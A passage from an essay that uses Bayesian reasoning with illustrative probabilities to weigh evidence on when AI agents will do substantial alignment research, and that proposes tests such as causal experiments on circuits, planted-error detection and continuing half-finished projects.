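A forecaster who accepts some of each argument needs a way to decide how far the record should move a forecast. The early hypothesis is that AI does substantial alignment research by the end of 2028, and the late hypothesis is that it doesn't do so until after 2035. To keep the calculation simple, we ignore the dates in between and start from even odds. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

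Bayes' rule says how an observation should change the odds:

new odds = old odds × *P*(observation | early) / *P*(observation | late)

Three years of rising label scores are only weak evidence for the early hypothesis, because scores were likely to rise under either hypothesis as people kept finding better units, prompts and examples. If, for example, the probability of a rise was 0.95 under the early hypothesis and 0.90 under the late one, the rise moves the odds of the early hypothesis from 1 to 1.06, and its probability from 50 per cent to about 51.

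The next observation is that agents don't yet match experts at causal tests. If this has a probability of 0.4 under the early hypothesis and 0.8 under the late one, the odds of early against late halve to 0.53, and the probability of the early hypothesis falls to about 35 per cent. If the 0.4 is 0.7 instead, the odds are 0.92, and the probability of the early hypothesis falls only to about 48 per cent.

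The choice between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore matters much more than the label scores. Each is the chance that agents don't yet match experts at the end of 2026 if the early hypothesis is true, and the choice depends on how soon that hypothesis implies they should. If agents are equally likely to match experts at any time in the five years before the end of 2028, two of those years remain at the end of 2026, so the chance is 0.4. If they are equally likely to do so at any time in the last 34 months of that period, 24 months remain, so the chance is about 0.7.

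Agents may master testing what one component does years before they can run a project, because it is a much smaller job. But both jobs may depend on the same skill, noticing when the evidence contradicts your own hypothesis. If so, agents could acquire both at nearly the same time, and their present weakness would be little evidence of what they could do in 2028.

The observation is also uncertain, because nobody has tested the newest models in all of these studies. Suppose a forecaster is only 70 per cent sure that the best current agents still fall short of experts. With the same values of 0.4 and 0.8, the early hypothesis would have a probability of 35 per cent if they fall short and 76 per cent if they don't. The weighted average is 47 per cent, so this doubt removes most of the observation's effect.

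It would also be a mistake to treat agents' trouble with features, circuits and whole-model audits as three independent observations. If each had a probability of 0.4 under the early hypothesis and 0.8 under the alternative, together they would lower the probability of the early hypothesis to 12 per cent. But the feature study by Parkhamchuk and Payne and the AuditBench study used the same small model, and a single tendency to misread evidence could explain much of the trouble in all three areas.

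Given these numbers, the record alone justifies at most a modest shift towards the late hypothesis. A forecaster who claims a larger shift in either direction should first say when they expect agents to match experts at causal tests, and why.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

A more useful observation would be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The table gives illustrative probabilities, under each hypothesis, for five things that could happen by the end of 2027. It also gives the probability of the early hypothesis after each observation, starting from even odds each time.

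| Observation by the end of 2027 | If early | If late | Early hypothesis if it happens | Early hypothesis if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label scores rise again | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Agents match experts at causal tests on an unpublished circuit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 25% |
| Reviewers working with agents find most errors planted in a body of research | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | 38% |
| Original authors accept most of the agents' answers to open-ended questions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% | 27% |
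| Agents continue half-finished projects as well as people do | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

For the causal tests, researchers would give agents and experts the same circuit, tools and time. Raters who didn't know whether an agent or an expert wrote each explanation would judge whether each experiment could have disproved the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues already had people rate agents' plans this way, though without experts for comparison. Repeating the ratings with every new generation of models would also measure the rate of improvement, which both arguments lack.

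In the planted-error test from Bowkis and colleagues, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. The test measures the ability they argue will fail, using cases where the right answers are known. A good result would be limited evidence, because planted errors may be easier to find than unintended ones.

Testing agents on open-ended questions would require more than the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues tried, and fairer judging. The authors who judge the answers should receive unlabeled answers from both people and agents, since they might reject the people's answers too.

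Continuing half-finished projects is the closest of the five to substantial alignment research, because the agent has to interpret the results so far and decide what to do next. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, so that the model can't have seen the results. They also propose testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, where treating the events as independent gives the wrong answer. This test would take fewer resources than a research project, and it measures a skill that an agent would need to combine ten studies that share an assumption.

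Failures would also be informative, especially if they were concentrated in some research steps. If the next few generations of models got better at writing experimental code but not at planning tests that could prove their hypotheses wrong, that would count against the premise that the remaining steps improve as fast as the others. If both skills improved together, sceptics would have to explain why the agents' judgement would stop improving before it was good enough for a whole project.
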